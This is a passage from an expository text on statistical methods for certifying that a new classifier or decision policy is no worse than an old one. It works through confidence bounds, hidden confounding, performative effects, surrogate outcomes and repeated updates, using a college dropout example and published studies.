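The t bound can fail even when all the causal assumptions hold. In the earlier example, a college flagged one student in ten at random, and the candidate flags everyone. With a test part of 100 students, the t bound fell below the true dropout rate 37% of the time instead of 5%. With 1,000 students, it fell below the true rate 6.6% of the time. How many records are enough depends on how rare the large weights are. Weber and colleagues accept that the t bound may hold only approximately in small samples.

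The limit was also an approximation. In both experiments, the researchers set it at each group's average effect in the log, but the proof treats it as a fixed number and so does not cover errors in estimating it. A college with 5,000 students in its log and a true dropout rate of 26% would calculate a rate of 26.6% or more about one time in six, and so set its limit too high. The harm is smaller than this suggests, because a log with unusually many dropouts tends to raise the candidate's estimate too.

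### Testing the difference directly

If the college wants its new classifier to be no worse than the old one, it doesn't need to calculate a limit at all. It can estimate the difference between the two from each record:

E[(w − 1)R] = E[R(π)] − E[R(β)],

where w is the importance weight. The term wR estimates the candidate's effect, and R on its own is the old classifier's effect on the same student. The college then tests whether the average difference is below zero.

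In the table of 2,000 students, each of the 60 dropouts among flagged type A students counts as 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and each of the 120 among unflagged type A students counts as 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. For type B, the 160 flagged dropouts count as −0.75 each and the 180 unflagged ones as 0.5 each. The total is 30 − 90 − 120 + 90 = −90, which means 90 fewer dropouts, or a dropout rate 4.5 percentage points lower.

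This method also needs less data because the values now run from −0.75 to 0.5, a range of 1.25 instead of 1.5, and much of the chance variation cancels. This table gives the number of students needed in the test part if the estimates equal the true values and δ is 5%.

| What the college tests | Hoeffding bound | t bound |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate's dropout rate against a fixed limit of 26% | 1,660 | 310 |
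| The difference between the candidate and the old classifier | 1,160 | 145 |
| The same difference, after subtracting 0.29 from every R | 580 | 100 |

The last row also subtracts the same number from every R. Since the weights average 1, this leaves the expected difference unchanged, but it can reduce the noise. *Δ-OPE* (Jeunen and Ustimenko, 2024) derives the number that reduces the variance most, which is 0.29 here. The college should calculate it from the search part, so that the test part stays independent.

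Testing the difference does not always help. Jeunen and Ustimenko start from the standard formula

Var(difference) = Var(candidate) + Var(old) − 2 × Cov(candidate, old),

so the difference is less noisy than the candidate's own estimate only if the covariance is more than half the old classifier's variance. For a yes-or-no effect such as dropout, in a log that the old classifier collected, this condition has a simple form. The candidate's dropout rate has to be more than half the old one's. At 21.5% against 26%, it easily is.

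Jeunen and Ustimenko, who work on recommendation systems, repeated their simulations 1,000 times and found that testing the difference gave narrower ranges and detected real differences more often. They also used the idea to train recommenders for a video platform. A recommender trained on its estimated improvement over the existing one raised the target measure by 0.14% to 0.32%, while one trained on its own estimated value raised it by 0.04% to 0.27%. The simulations are better evidence than these trials, because the two ranges overlap and the first trial had more than twice as many users. *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same idea to systems that make a series of decisions.

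If the limit comes from outside, for instance from a regulator, the college still has to test against that number.

### Predictions the old classifier rarely made

The amount of data THEIA needs depends heavily on how often the old classifier made the predictions the candidate favours. In the table below, the old classifier flags students at random and the candidate flags everyone. A tenth of flagged students drop out, δ is 5%, and the college wants a safety margin of 5 points.

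| Old classifier's chance of flagging | Largest weight | Hoeffding bound | Empirical Bernstein bound | t bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2,400 | 1,150 | 210 |
| 10% | 10 | 60,000 | 5,900 | 1,070 |
| 1% | 100 | 6 million | 59,000 | 10,800 |

With the Hoeffding bound, the number of students needed grows with the square of the largest weight. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) explains that Bernstein-type bounds depend instead on the average squared weight, which is much smaller when large weights are rare. The empirical Bernstein bound estimates the variance from the log, as the t bound does, but adds a correction that keeps it valid at any sample size. Because of this correction, it needs about five times as many students as the t bound.

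Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, offer a newer bound, which they derive from an imaginary gamble. Somebody proposes that a system's average reward is ν, and a gambler bets that it is higher. At each record she stakes a share b of her money, and the record multiplies her wealth by

1 − b + bY/ν,

where Y is the weighted reward. If the average really is ν, her wealth does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 times the starting amount is at most 5%. If it does reach that amount in the actual log, one can reject ν. The lower bound on the reward is the smallest value that she cannot reject.

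This bound is valid at any sample size and doesn't require knowing the largest weight. Ryu and colleagues prove that their method's shortfall from the best available system depends on the standard deviation of the weighted rewards, which improves on earlier results. The method also beat existing ones in their tests. But limiting harm requires an upper bound on a bad outcome, and theirs is a lower bound on a good one. They describe such upper bounds as much harder to get when the weights could be arbitrarily large. For dropout, the college can get an upper bound by putting a lower bound on the share of students who stay and subtracting it from 100%. Weber and colleagues designed THEIA to work with any confidence bound on an average, so the college could replace the t bound with this one or the empirical Bernstein bound.

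They respond to worries about rare predictions by arguing that the test filters out candidates far from the old classifier, because those candidates' margins are too wide. They add that each person gets only one prediction, so weights do not multiply over a long series of decisions, and that they saw no problems with high variance in their experiments, even with little data.

This reply works for the Hoeffding bound, where the college calculates the margin from the largest possible weight. It is less convincing for the t bound they used, where the margin depends on the weighted effects that happen to be in the sample. In the example with 100 students, the candidate differed from the old classifier as much as possible, yet it would have passed any limit 37% of the time.

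Even where the filter works, a log of ordinary size can usually support only modest changes to the classifier. A candidate very different from the old classifier can pass if its benefit is large enough, but that condition is hard to meet when the old classifier rarely made the same predictions. For example, suppose a college has only type A students, and its old classifier flags 1% of them at random. The dropout rate is 29.8%, and flagging everyone would cut it to 10%. With 2,000 students in the test part, about 20 of them flagged, the empirical Bernstein bound for that candidate is typically around 72% and the Hoeffding bound is higher still, so the college gets No Solution Found. The college might prefer to flag a tenth of students first to collect a more informative log, but that change would fail the same test, so the college would have to make it without a certificate.

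## What can be guaranteed when past predictions were not random?

Many institutions have no log of random predictions for THEIA to use. Some follow a fixed rule, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that the log of such a rule is not enough on its own to determine what a different prediction would have done. Others leave the choice to a person, who may rely on information that nobody records. In either case, the institution may still be able to calculate a range that contains the new classifier's effect, an approach statisticians call partial identification. It can then adopt the classifier only if the worst value in the range is acceptable.

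### The range for a group nobody flagged

The college from the earlier example flags every type A student and no type B student. The dropout rate is 10% for type A and 30% for type B, or 20% overall. If the college flagged everyone instead, nothing would change for type A students, so the new overall rate would depend on how type B students fare with tutoring.

If the college assumes nothing, anywhere from none to all of the type B students might drop out. The overall rate would then be between 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0% = 5% and 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 100% = 55%. The college can narrow this range only by making an assumption about tutoring, since more records would not help.

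| Assumption | Type B dropout with tutoring | Overall dropout if everyone is flagged | Certified as no worse than 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 5% to 55% | no |
| Tutoring never raises dropout | 0% to 30% | 5% to 20% | yes |
| Tutoring changes dropout by at most 20 points either way | 10% to 50% | 10% to 30% | no |
| (The truth) | 40% | 25% | |

The assumption that tutoring never raises dropout is enough to certify the change, but it is false for type B. A college might still rely on it, because it sounds safe and is consistent with the log, and the college's dropout rate would then rise to 25%. The assumption that tutoring changes dropout by at most 20 points either way is true, and its range contains 25%, but it is not enough to certify the change. The arithmetic is correct in every row, so a bound can be wrong only if its assumption is false.

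### A limit on how fast outcomes can change

If the old rule depended on a score, the college can make the weaker assumption that students with similar scores respond similarly to tutoring. In the earlier example of a placement test with a cut-off, the dropout rate jumps at 50 marks from 10% with tutoring to 30% without it, then falls by 0.4 percentage points with each extra mark.

Now suppose that the dropout rate with tutoring cannot change by more than λ percentage points per mark. For a student who scores s, above the cut-off, that rate is at most

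10 + λ(s − 50),

while the rate without tutoring is 30 − 0.4(s − 50). Tutoring cannot do harm as long as the upper limit on the rate with tutoring is no higher than the rate without it, which is true up to

s = 50 + 20/(λ + 0.4).

If λ is 0.4, the college can safely extend tutoring to students who score up to 75. If λ is 1.6, it can go up to 60, and if λ is 4, only up to 54. This assumption is weaker than separability, but it can still be wrong. If students who score above 60 attend an honours seminar that clashes with tutoring, their response might jump at 60, and the log would not show it.

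Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, turn this reasoning into a general method. They consider every pattern of outcomes m that fits both the log and the assumed limit, and choose

the rule π that maximises min over m of [V(π, m) − V(old rule)].

V is the average benefit, so higher is better. For each possible rule, the method finds the pattern under which that rule compares worst with the old one, then picks the rule whose worst comparison is best. The old rule scores zero because it is being compared with itself. The chosen rule therefore scores at least zero, which means it is at least as good as the old rule if the true pattern is among those considered. Ben-Michael and colleagues stress that this guarantee holds only if the assumption is correct, and that "safe" means safe by the values of whoever defined the benefit.

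A real log also has chance errors, so the method replaces each observed rate with a confidence interval and allows any pattern whose rates fall within the intervals. The new rule is then no worse than the old one with roughly the chosen confidence, apart from an error term that shrinks as the log grows. Higher confidence requires wider intervals, which make the method more likely to keep the old rule.

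### Fewer warnings about violent crime

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to the Public Safety Assessment, a points system that helps judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, decide whom to release before trial. One part flags people at elevated risk of committing a violent crime while awaiting trial. It flags everyone with four or more out of a possible six points.

The data came from a trial with 1,891 cases. The trial randomized whether the judge saw the assessment, but not the assessment's contents. The judge saw it in 948 cases. Everyone with five points had a flag, so the trial provided no direct evidence of how they would have fared without one.

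The researchers compared violent crime in cases where the judge saw the assessment with cases where the judge did not, to measure the difference the assessment made at each number of points. They then assumed a limit on how much this difference could change from one point to the next. They based the limit on the largest change they observed, which was 1.6 percentage points among unflagged cases and 43.3 among flagged ones. To be cautious, they multiplied these figures by a factor C between 1 and 10.

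Because of the two figures, the data could only support flagging fewer people. The effect of an assessment without a flag hardly varied, so the researchers could extend it to people with four or five points. But the effect varied so much when there was a flag that it put almost no limit on what would happen if the system flagged people with fewer than four points.

Ben-Michael and colleagues then had to decide how bad a violent crime is compared with a flag. If it is up to seven times as bad, the method raises the threshold from four points to six, even with C at 10, which would cut the number of people flagged by 95%. With C at 3, the method returns to the old threshold once a violent crime is 13 times as bad as a flag. The new threshold looks better because seeing the assessment made judges over 30 percentage points more likely to require cash bail for people with five or six points, but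 violent crime did not fall correspondingly among those with five.

This guarantee allows violent crime to rise, as long as the rise matters less than the reduction in flags. The confidence level was 80%, so the intervals could miss the truth up to one time in five. The ratio of seven may also be too low. The paper cites a survey in which half the respondents rated being assaulted as equivalent to between five days and six months in jail. If a flag added three days of detention on average, an assault equivalent to six months would be 60 times as bad as a flag, far above the range in which the new threshold holds. Ben-Michael and colleagues say that a larger ratio than the survey's may be appropriate, because a flag is not the same as detention.

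### When an adviser saw more than the log shows

If an adviser chose whom to flag, the problem is hidden confounding. The marginal sensitivity model, which Tan proposed in 2006, limits how much the adviser's unrecorded knowledge can have mattered. It assumes that an unseen factor can multiply or divide the odds of a decision by at most Γ. The odds are the chance that the decision happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (Ishikawa, He and Kanamori, 2023) credits a fast algorithm from 2019 with reviving interest in the model.

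Suppose an adviser flagged 600 of 1,000 type A students, and 60 of those 600 dropped out. Of the 400 she did not flag, 120 dropped out. The overall dropout rate under her choices was 18%, and the college wants to know whether flagging all 1,000 would be at least as good.

Without hidden confounding, each flagged student stands in for 1,000/600 = 1.67 students, so the estimate is 60 × 1.67 = 100 dropouts, or 10%. With hidden confounding, a recorded weight w could really be anything from

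1 + (w − 1)/Γ to 1 + Γ(w − 1).

If Γ is 2, each weight is between 1.33 and 2.33. In the worst case, each of the 60 dropouts has a weight of 2.33, so together they count as 140 dropouts, and the 540 students who stayed share the remaining weight. The dropout rate if everyone were flagged is therefore at most 14%. Since 60 of those 140 are students who did drop out, the other 80 must come from the 400 the adviser passed over. Those 400 would then drop out at a rate of 20% with tutoring, twice the rate of the students she chose.

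| Γ | Worst-case dropout with tutoring among students the adviser did not flag | Worst-case dropout if all type A students are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 14% |
| 3 | 30% | 18% |
| 4 | 40% | 22% |

The change is certified up to a Γ of 3. At Γ = 3, in the worst case, tutoring does nothing and the whole gap between flagged and unflagged students comes from which students the adviser picked. These figures leave out chance error, and accounting for it would add a safety margin. A bigger log shrinks that margin but does not change the uncertainty from Γ.

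### Improving on a baseline despite confounding

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, use this model to search for a new policy. A policy's regret here is how much worse its average outcome is than that of a baseline such as current practice. They calculate each policy's regret under the least favourable weights that Γ allows, and choose the policy with the lowest worst-case regret. The search alternates between two steps. The first ranks each record by how unfavourable it is to the policy, then gives high weights to the records above a cutoff and low weights to the rest. The second adjusts the policy to do better under those weights.

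The baseline has zero regret, so if it is among the permitted policies, the chosen policy's worst-case regret is zero or less. Kallus and Zhou prove that, with high probability, the chosen policy's true regret is no greater than this worst-case value plus an error that shrinks with more data. The proof assumes that Γ is large enough.

They tested the method on hormone replacement therapy, where hidden confounding had already misled doctors. In the observational part of the Women's Health Initiative, a large US study, women on the therapy had 40–50% less coronary heart disease. In the study's randomised trial, researchers had to stop the treatment early because heart disease was more common among treated women. One common explanation is that women who chose the therapy also tended to exercise and eat well, which the records did not capture.

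Kallus and Zhou learned treatment policies from 48,458 observational records and evaluated them on 13,594 women from the trial. The outcome was systolic blood pressure, minus a bonus for each treated woman to represent the therapy's other benefits. With a bonus of 0.93, policies from two standard methods did worse than treating nobody, while the new method did better than treating nobody at some values of Γ. With a small bonus, the new method avoided the harm the standard methods caused but found no improvement. With a large bonus, it treated too few women, and a standard method did better.

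The experiment used real women and their real blood pressures but an invented bonus, so it is not evidence about who should take hormones. It does show that the method can prevent harm from confounding that nobody had simulated. But caution forgoes benefits when the treatment is good for nearly everyone, and an analyst who has only the observational records cannot know whether caution is preventing harm or forgoing benefits.

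### Sharper bounds

A bound is sharp if no tighter one is possible under the same assumptions. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that Kallus and Zhou's bounds are not sharp. Kallus and Zhou let every weight take its least favourable value and then divide by the total. In the adviser example with Γ at 2, the 60 dropouts count as 140 students and the 540 others as 720, so the bound is 140 out of 860, or 16.3%. The sharp bound is 14% because it also requires the weights for type A to add up to the actual 1,000 students. With the looser bound, the college could certify the change only up to a Γ of about 2.3 instead of 3.

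Hess and colleagues derive a formula for the sharp bound, so there is no need to search for the worst weights at every step. Their estimator also has the lowest variance an unbiased method can achieve in large samples. They compared the methods on simulated data with different amounts of hidden confounding. This table shows how much each method's policy improved the average outcome compared with choosing treatments at random.

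| True Γ | Standard weighting | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

With mild confounding, ignoring it worked best. With stronger confounding, the standard method lost nearly all its benefit, and the sharp method kept much more of its benefit than the older robust method. Both robust methods had the advantage of being given the true Γ.

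The two robust methods also have different aims. Kallus and Zhou minimise the worst-case change from a baseline, whereas Hess and colleagues mainly minimise the worst-case outcome. Suppose a college currently flags no students, and knows only that the dropout rate would be 10–30% with tutoring and 15–35% without. Flagging everyone would lower the worst-case dropout rate from 35% to 30%. But it could also double the actual rate, from 15% to 30%, so a college that wants to avoid making things worse would not do it.

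Hess and colleagues describe the two aims as equivalent. They are equivalent if the baseline's results are known, as they are when the baseline is the policy the institution followed while it collected the log, because subtracting a known number from every policy's score does not change their order. They are not equivalent in general. Kallus and Zhou note that the choice of baseline changes the policy their method produces, and *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) treats the two aims as separate criteria that coincide when there is no hidden confounding. So the table partly reflects a difference in aims. As Γ grows, Kallus and Zhou's method falls back on its baseline, which leaves little improvement to measure.

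Hess and colleagues provide a second bound for institutions that need a guarantee about the change itself. It compares the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case. In the example, this gives a possible increase of 30 − 15 = 15 points.

### Choosing the limit

The log can show that a smoothness limit is too strict. If the dropout rate among tutored students already changes by 0.4 points per mark below the cut-off, λ can't be less than 0.4. This is why Ben-Michael and colleagues start from the largest change they observed. But no log can show that the limit is loose enough, because any violation would be among students who never got tutoring. For Γ, the log can't even show that a value is too strict, since the strictest value, 1, is compatible with any log.

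Kallus and Zhou suggest using recorded factors as a yardstick. An analyst leaves out one recorded factor at a time and checks how much the odds of treatment change. In the hormone data, leaving out most factors changed the odds by a multiple of between 0.8 and 1.2, although age mattered more. Kallus and Zhou conclude that anyone who thinks no hidden factor is as informative as age should worry about a Γ of up to about 1.2. (A multiple of 0.8 would actually correspond to 1.25.)

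They then calculate the worst case for a policy designed for one value of Γ under other values. A policy designed for 1.05 could do considerable harm if the true value were between 1.1 and 1.2. One designed for 1.14 appeared safe up to 1.2 and lost little benefit if there was less confounding. This is a sensible way to choose between policies, but deciding which values of Γ are plausible requires a judgement about something nobody measured. For example, a healthy lifestyle might well predict who takes hormones as strongly as age does.

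Good results at a particular Γ do not show that it is the right one. Hess and colleagues took data from a large randomised stroke trial, deleted 60% of the records in two groups of patients, and hid the blood pressure readings that defined those groups. Their method gave the best results with Γ at 24, but the deletions could have changed the relative odds of a treatment by a factor of at most 1/0.4 × 1/0.4 = 6.25. The researchers could tell which Γ worked best only because they had the trial to check against.

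An institution can calculate how large Γ would have to be to overturn the decision, rather than choose a single value. For the college with the adviser, Γ would have to be 3. She flagged 60% of type A students, which is odds of 1.5, and dividing by 3 gives odds of 0.5, or a chance of one in three. The college would therefore ask whether she could have flagged as few as a third of the students who were going to drop out even with tutoring. People who know her and how she worked can at least discuss that question, but a small randomised trial would answer it better.

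### Does caution just protect the old rule?

Ben-Michael and colleagues admit that their criterion has "a strong bias toward the status quo". Apart from the violence flag, they found no strong support for changing any part of the assessment. Two of its scores have six levels each, and the data contained too little information about how people would fare at a level other than their own. For the bail recommendation, the effects were small and there were few relevant cases. In one important category, the system had recommended cash bail for only three people.

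They reply that when decisions have such serious consequences, policymakers should be able to limit the chance that a new system does worse than the existing one. They add that a lack of evidence for change does not make the existing system desirable. The violence flag also shows that a cautious method can recommend a big change when the data allow it.

This reply is convincing if the old rule has a good record. It is weaker if somebody adopted the old rule with no more evidence than there is for the new one, because the method counts the harm a change might cause but not the harm it might prevent. For the college that flags only type A, keeping the rule happens to be right. But unless the college assumed something about type B, the method would also have kept the rule if tutoring everyone could have cut dropout to 10%.

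Ben-Michael and colleagues mention an alternative that counts both kinds of mistake. The college would compare each rule with the best one it could have chosen with full knowledge, and pick the rule with the smallest worst-case shortfall. With no assumptions about type B, keeping the old rule could mean a dropout rate 15 points higher than necessary, and flagging everyone could mean one 35 points higher. Flagging a random 30% of type B students limits the shortfall to 10.5 points either way. The college could still do worse than today, with dropout rising from 20% to as much as 30.5%. In fact it would rise to 21.5%, or 15 extra dropouts per thousand students. But because type B students would be tutored at random, the college could learn from the new log that tutoring hurts them.

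## What changes when people adapt, effects are slow or models are updated?

All the guarantees so far assume that next year's students will resemble the students in the log. The new classifier can make that false, because people may change their behavior once they learn what it rewards. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted and offers extra follow-up care to those at high risk. A patient who knows this may exaggerate their symptoms at discharge to get that care.

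The same thing could happen at the college. Suppose it determines a student's type from a questionnaire, and some type B students who want free tutoring give type A answers. The candidate would flag these students 90% of the time instead of 10%, so their dropout rate would be 39% instead of 31%. If more than three in eight type B students did this, the dropout rate for type B would exceed the college's limit of 34%. There would be little sign of this in the log, because the old classifier flagged the two types with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which gave students much less reason to lie.

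### Stable models and good models

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues proposed the now-standard way to describe such changes, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner survey it. Its main tool is the distribution map D(θ), which gives the population of features and outcomes that would result from using a model with settings θ. The map covers changes in features, such as false answers, as well as changes in outcomes. It simplifies by assuming that the same model always leads to the same population, whatever the institution did before.

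Once the population depends on the model, "the best model" can mean two things:

- **Performatively stable:** Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ)) for every other model θ′.
- **Performatively optimal:** Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) for every other model θ′.

A stable model has the lowest risk, meaning average prediction error, on the population that results from its own use. An institution can check this with current data. An optimal model has the lowest risk when each model is judged on the population that it would itself produce, and current data generally aren't enough to check that.

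In an earlier example, a lender charged riskier applicants more interest, which raised their real chance of default by 5 percentage points for every 10 points of predicted risk. Suppose the lender predicts a single default rate for a whole group. The group's base rate is the default rate it would have if the lender predicted zero.

| Base rate | Model | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Average squared error |
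|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | stable | 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| 20% | optimal | 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 40% | stable | 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| 40% | optimal | 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

A lender that starts by predicting 0% for the first group will see 20% default. If it keeps retraining, it will predict 20%, then 30%, then 35%, and approach 40%. At 40%, the prediction matches the default rate, so retraining no longer changes it, even though the interest rate causes half of these defaults. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles at a stable model like this if the population's sensitivity, meaning how much it changes when the model changes, is low enough for the loss function.

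The optimal model isn't necessarily better for borrowers. In the second group, the lender minimizes its errors by predicting that everyone will default, which raises the default rate to 90%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term steering, as opposed to learning, for cases where a model becomes more accurate by making people more predictable. Both definitions concern prediction error, so a lender that wants fewer defaults has to limit defaults separately.

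### Moving a threshold in small steps

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, look for a guarantee instead of an optimum. They take a finished model and adjust only a decision threshold, such as the predicted risk up to which a lender approves applicants automatically. The average loss R(k) at a threshold k must stay within a limit α after people have adapted to k:

Pr(R(k) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

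The method works in rounds:

1. Start at a threshold that is certain to be safe. The lender can start at zero, where it approves nobody automatically.
2. Collect a fresh sample of cases while the current threshold is in use.
3. Find the highest threshold k for which: loss on these cases at k + margin for chance error + τ × (k − current threshold) ≤ α.
4. Switch to that threshold and repeat, until a round moves the threshold by less than a set minimum.

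The term with τ allows for adaptation. Li and colleagues assume that when the threshold moves, the distribution of losses moves by at most γ times as much, and the user has to choose a τ at least as large as γ. The procedure also divides δ among the rounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold used then keeps the loss at or below α, and the final threshold's loss is within a chosen distance of α, so it is not needlessly strict.

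Suppose the lender automatically approves bad loans for 0.2k of all applicants before anyone adapts, and for 0.2k + 0.3kj once applicants have adapted to a threshold j. The limit is 10%, the margin for chance error is 2 percentage points, and τ is 0.3.

| Round | New threshold | Bad loans after applicants adapt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 23.4% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 26.3% | 7.3% |
| 4 | 27.5% | 7.8% |

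A lender that ignored adaptation would have moved straight to a 40% threshold, because the loss estimated from the first sample is 8%. Once applicants adapted, 12.8% would be bad loans.

Li and colleagues tested the method on real credit records with simulated adaptation. Applicants lowered their predicted risk by 30 points whenever that was enough to get them approved, but their actual chance of trouble stayed the same. The limit was 30%, δ was 10%, and each round used 2,000 cases. γ was at most 1.38, and the method met its guarantee whenever τ was at least γ, as well as for some smaller values. To limit the average loss among the worst-affected tenth of cases, τ had to be ten times γ, and each round used 10,000 cases.

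Li and colleagues could check γ because they had written the formula for how applicants adapt. A real lender can only learn how applicants respond to a threshold by using it. Li and colleagues suggest estimating γ from knowledge of the field, so the guarantee is only as good as that estimate. The method also has to start from a setting with no loss, and the college has none, because 30% of students drop out even if it flags nobody. Each round also has to wait for outcomes, so four rounds using second-year dropout figures would take about eight years.

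### Limited tutoring places

Students can affect one another even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose the college has tutors for only half its students, which was enough under the old classifier, and now considers flagging everyone. The dropout rate estimated from the log is 25%, within the limit of 26%. But half the flagged students would get no tutor, and if tutors are assigned at random, the actual rate would be 27.5%.

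Statisticians call it interference when one person's outcome depends on another person's prediction. Interference also undermines the safety margin, because Hoeffding's inequality and the t-test assume that students' records are independent. If students attend tutorials in groups of 20 and affect one another there, 2,000 students may amount to only 100 independent records. Treating each group as one record raises the Hoeffding margin from 4.1 to 18.4 points.

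Even that doesn't correct the estimate. If a student's outcome depends on the flags of everyone in the group, the right importance weight is the product of all 20 individual weights, which can reach 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. No ordinary log is large enough for weights of that size. It is more practical to consider only candidates that flag about as many students as before, as the college's original one does. If the concern is friends influencing each other, the college could randomise whole tutorial groups or campuses, but it would then have far fewer units to compare.

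### Short-term stand-ins for long-term effects

The college could avoid the two-year wait by measuring something sooner, such as attendance in the first term. Researchers call this a surrogate outcome. In Athey and colleagues' surrogate index method, the analyst uses older records to learn how to predict the long-term outcome from short-term ones, then makes predictions for people in a new experiment and compares the groups' predicted outcomes.

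*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions that the method needs:

- **No hidden confounding in the experiment.** Random flags with known probabilities satisfy this.
- **Surrogacy.** Among people with the same features and short-term outcomes, the treatment tells us nothing more about the long-term outcome.
- **Comparability.** Short-term outcomes predict the long-term outcome in the same way in the older records and in the new experiment.

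Type B students show how surrogacy can fail. Suppose tutoring improves their attendance but cuts into their paid work.

| Type B students | Good attendance | Dropout with good attendance | Dropout with poor attendance | Overall dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 50% | 15% | 45% | 30% |
| Flagged, according to the surrogate | 70% | 15% | 45% | 24% |
| Flagged, in reality | 70% | 34% | 54% | 40% |

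Attendance doesn't capture the effect on students' finances, so the surrogate predicts that dropout will fall by 6 points when it actually rises by 10. If the college ran THEIA on the predicted dropout rates, a larger log would narrow the margin around the estimate but wouldn't correct this error.

A surrogate can mislead even when the whole effect passes through it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how this can happen when an unrecorded factor influences both the short-term and the long-term outcome. For example, motivated students might attend more and also drop out less, even if attendance itself has no effect on dropout. Getting other students to attend would then not reduce dropout, although the surrogate would still predict a 6-point benefit. The paper also describes the surrogate paradox, in which a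 change increases short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention.

An institution that only wants to choose between treatments can rely on a weaker assumption. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) proves that a surrogate index finds the best policy if the three assumptions hold. It also states a weaker condition, that the index gets the direction of the effect right for each kind of person. That can be enough to decide whom to tutor, but whether dropout stays below a limit also depends on the size of the effect.

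Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) checked surrogacy and comparability on 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash in *Many Hands Make Light Work*. If both assumptions hold and the relationships are linear, early results should predict later ones in the same way for the treatment's effects as for the untreated group's outcomes, but the two relationships differed (p = 0.000023). One common reason for such failures is that the treatment continues after the short-term measurement, as tutoring would.

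Hartog and colleagues instead use past experiments whose early effects followed a similar pattern to the new one's. Their method predicts the new experiment's later effect from the later effects of those experiments. With data from days 6 to 19, it predicted the effect on day 55 more accurately than two surrogate methods. The surrogate methods used daily averages because the researchers didn't have the individual records that a full surrogate index requires. Their own method gives no error range for its predictions, so it can't yet support a certificate. It also needs dozens of completed experiments, which a college, unlike a company such as DoorDash, doesn't have.

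### Simulating the long run

Another way to deal with slow effects is to predict them with a model of how people change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues did this for recommender systems in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They trained a model on users' past interactions to predict, before a new recommender was used, how it would shift users' preferences. They then penalised recommenders for causing shifts far from those the researchers considered safe. In tests with simulated users, the penalty avoided manipulative recommendations while still keeping users engaged.

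A simulation can cover a long series of decisions, for which importance weighting works badly because the weights multiply at every step. It can also compare policies that nobody has tried. But it needs a model of how people react, which THEIA was designed to do without, and small errors in such a model can compound. If a simulator overestimates a quantity's growth by 2% each month, its figure after two years will be about 61% too high. The tests with simulated users show that the approach can work when the model captures users' behaviour, but this is what a real institution would find hardest to check. Simulation therefore seems better suited to finding risks and rejecting bad candidates than to certifying good ones.

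### Twelve updates

The college will update the classifier even if the students never change. Suppose it tests twelve updates, each at a δ of 5%. If the tests are independent and every update is harmful, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If the tests are not independent, the chance could be as high as 60%.

The college can prevent this by making 5% the limit for the whole series. It could give each of twelve updates an equal share, or use shares that shrink quickly enough to total no more than 5% however many updates follow. Smaller shares widen the safety margins unless the college collects more test data. This table shows how much more data it needs to keep the same Hoeffding margin as a single test at 5%.

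| How the college divides 5% | First update | Twelfth update | Hundredth update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for twelve updates | 1.8 times | 1.8 times | not covered |
| Half of the remaining budget each time | 1.2 times | 3.8 times | 24 times |
| Shares proportional to 1/n² for the nth update | 1.2 times | 2.8 times | 4.2 times |

With equal shares, a test that needed 2,000 students now needs about 3,700. Each update requires students whose results did not influence earlier choices, so twelve updates need about 44,000 students in total, compared with 24,000 without the split.

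Limiting wrong decisions isn't enough if each correct decision allows a little harm. Suppose a rule lets each update raise the dropout rate by up to half a percentage point over the current classifier's. Twelve updates could then raise the rate from 26% to 32% without any testing errors. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied it in simulated updates to diagnostic software.

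In one simulation, a manufacturer kept proposing new versions of its model that were slightly worse in one respect and slightly better in another. The original version detected 79% of cases. Detection fell to about 72% under a rule that compared each new version only with the latest approved one, but was still 78% under a rule that compared it with every approved version and limited the total error rate. A third rule, which compares each new version only with the original, prevents small losses from adding up to a large drop below the original. But in another simulation, where the proposals alternately got better and worse, this third rule ended with only about half the improvement that the other two kept.

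The stricter rule lowered detection when the proposals were good. In a simulation where each new version was 4 points better than the current one, average detection over the period was 75% under the stricter rule, 77% under the rule that looked only at the latest version, and 79% if the regulator approved everything. A budget that never refills can also run so low that almost nothing passes, which is called "alpha-death". Feng and colleagues therefore restored the used budget after 15 steps. Their rule limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any such period, so there could be about two over 150 steps. They concluded that an automatic rule cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit, and they suggested a thorough expert review every couple of years. All their simulations measured predictive accuracy rather than patients' outcomes, and most assumed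 an unchanging population. In one simulation, the population changed so much that the better version also kept changing, and the stricter rule let bad updates through.

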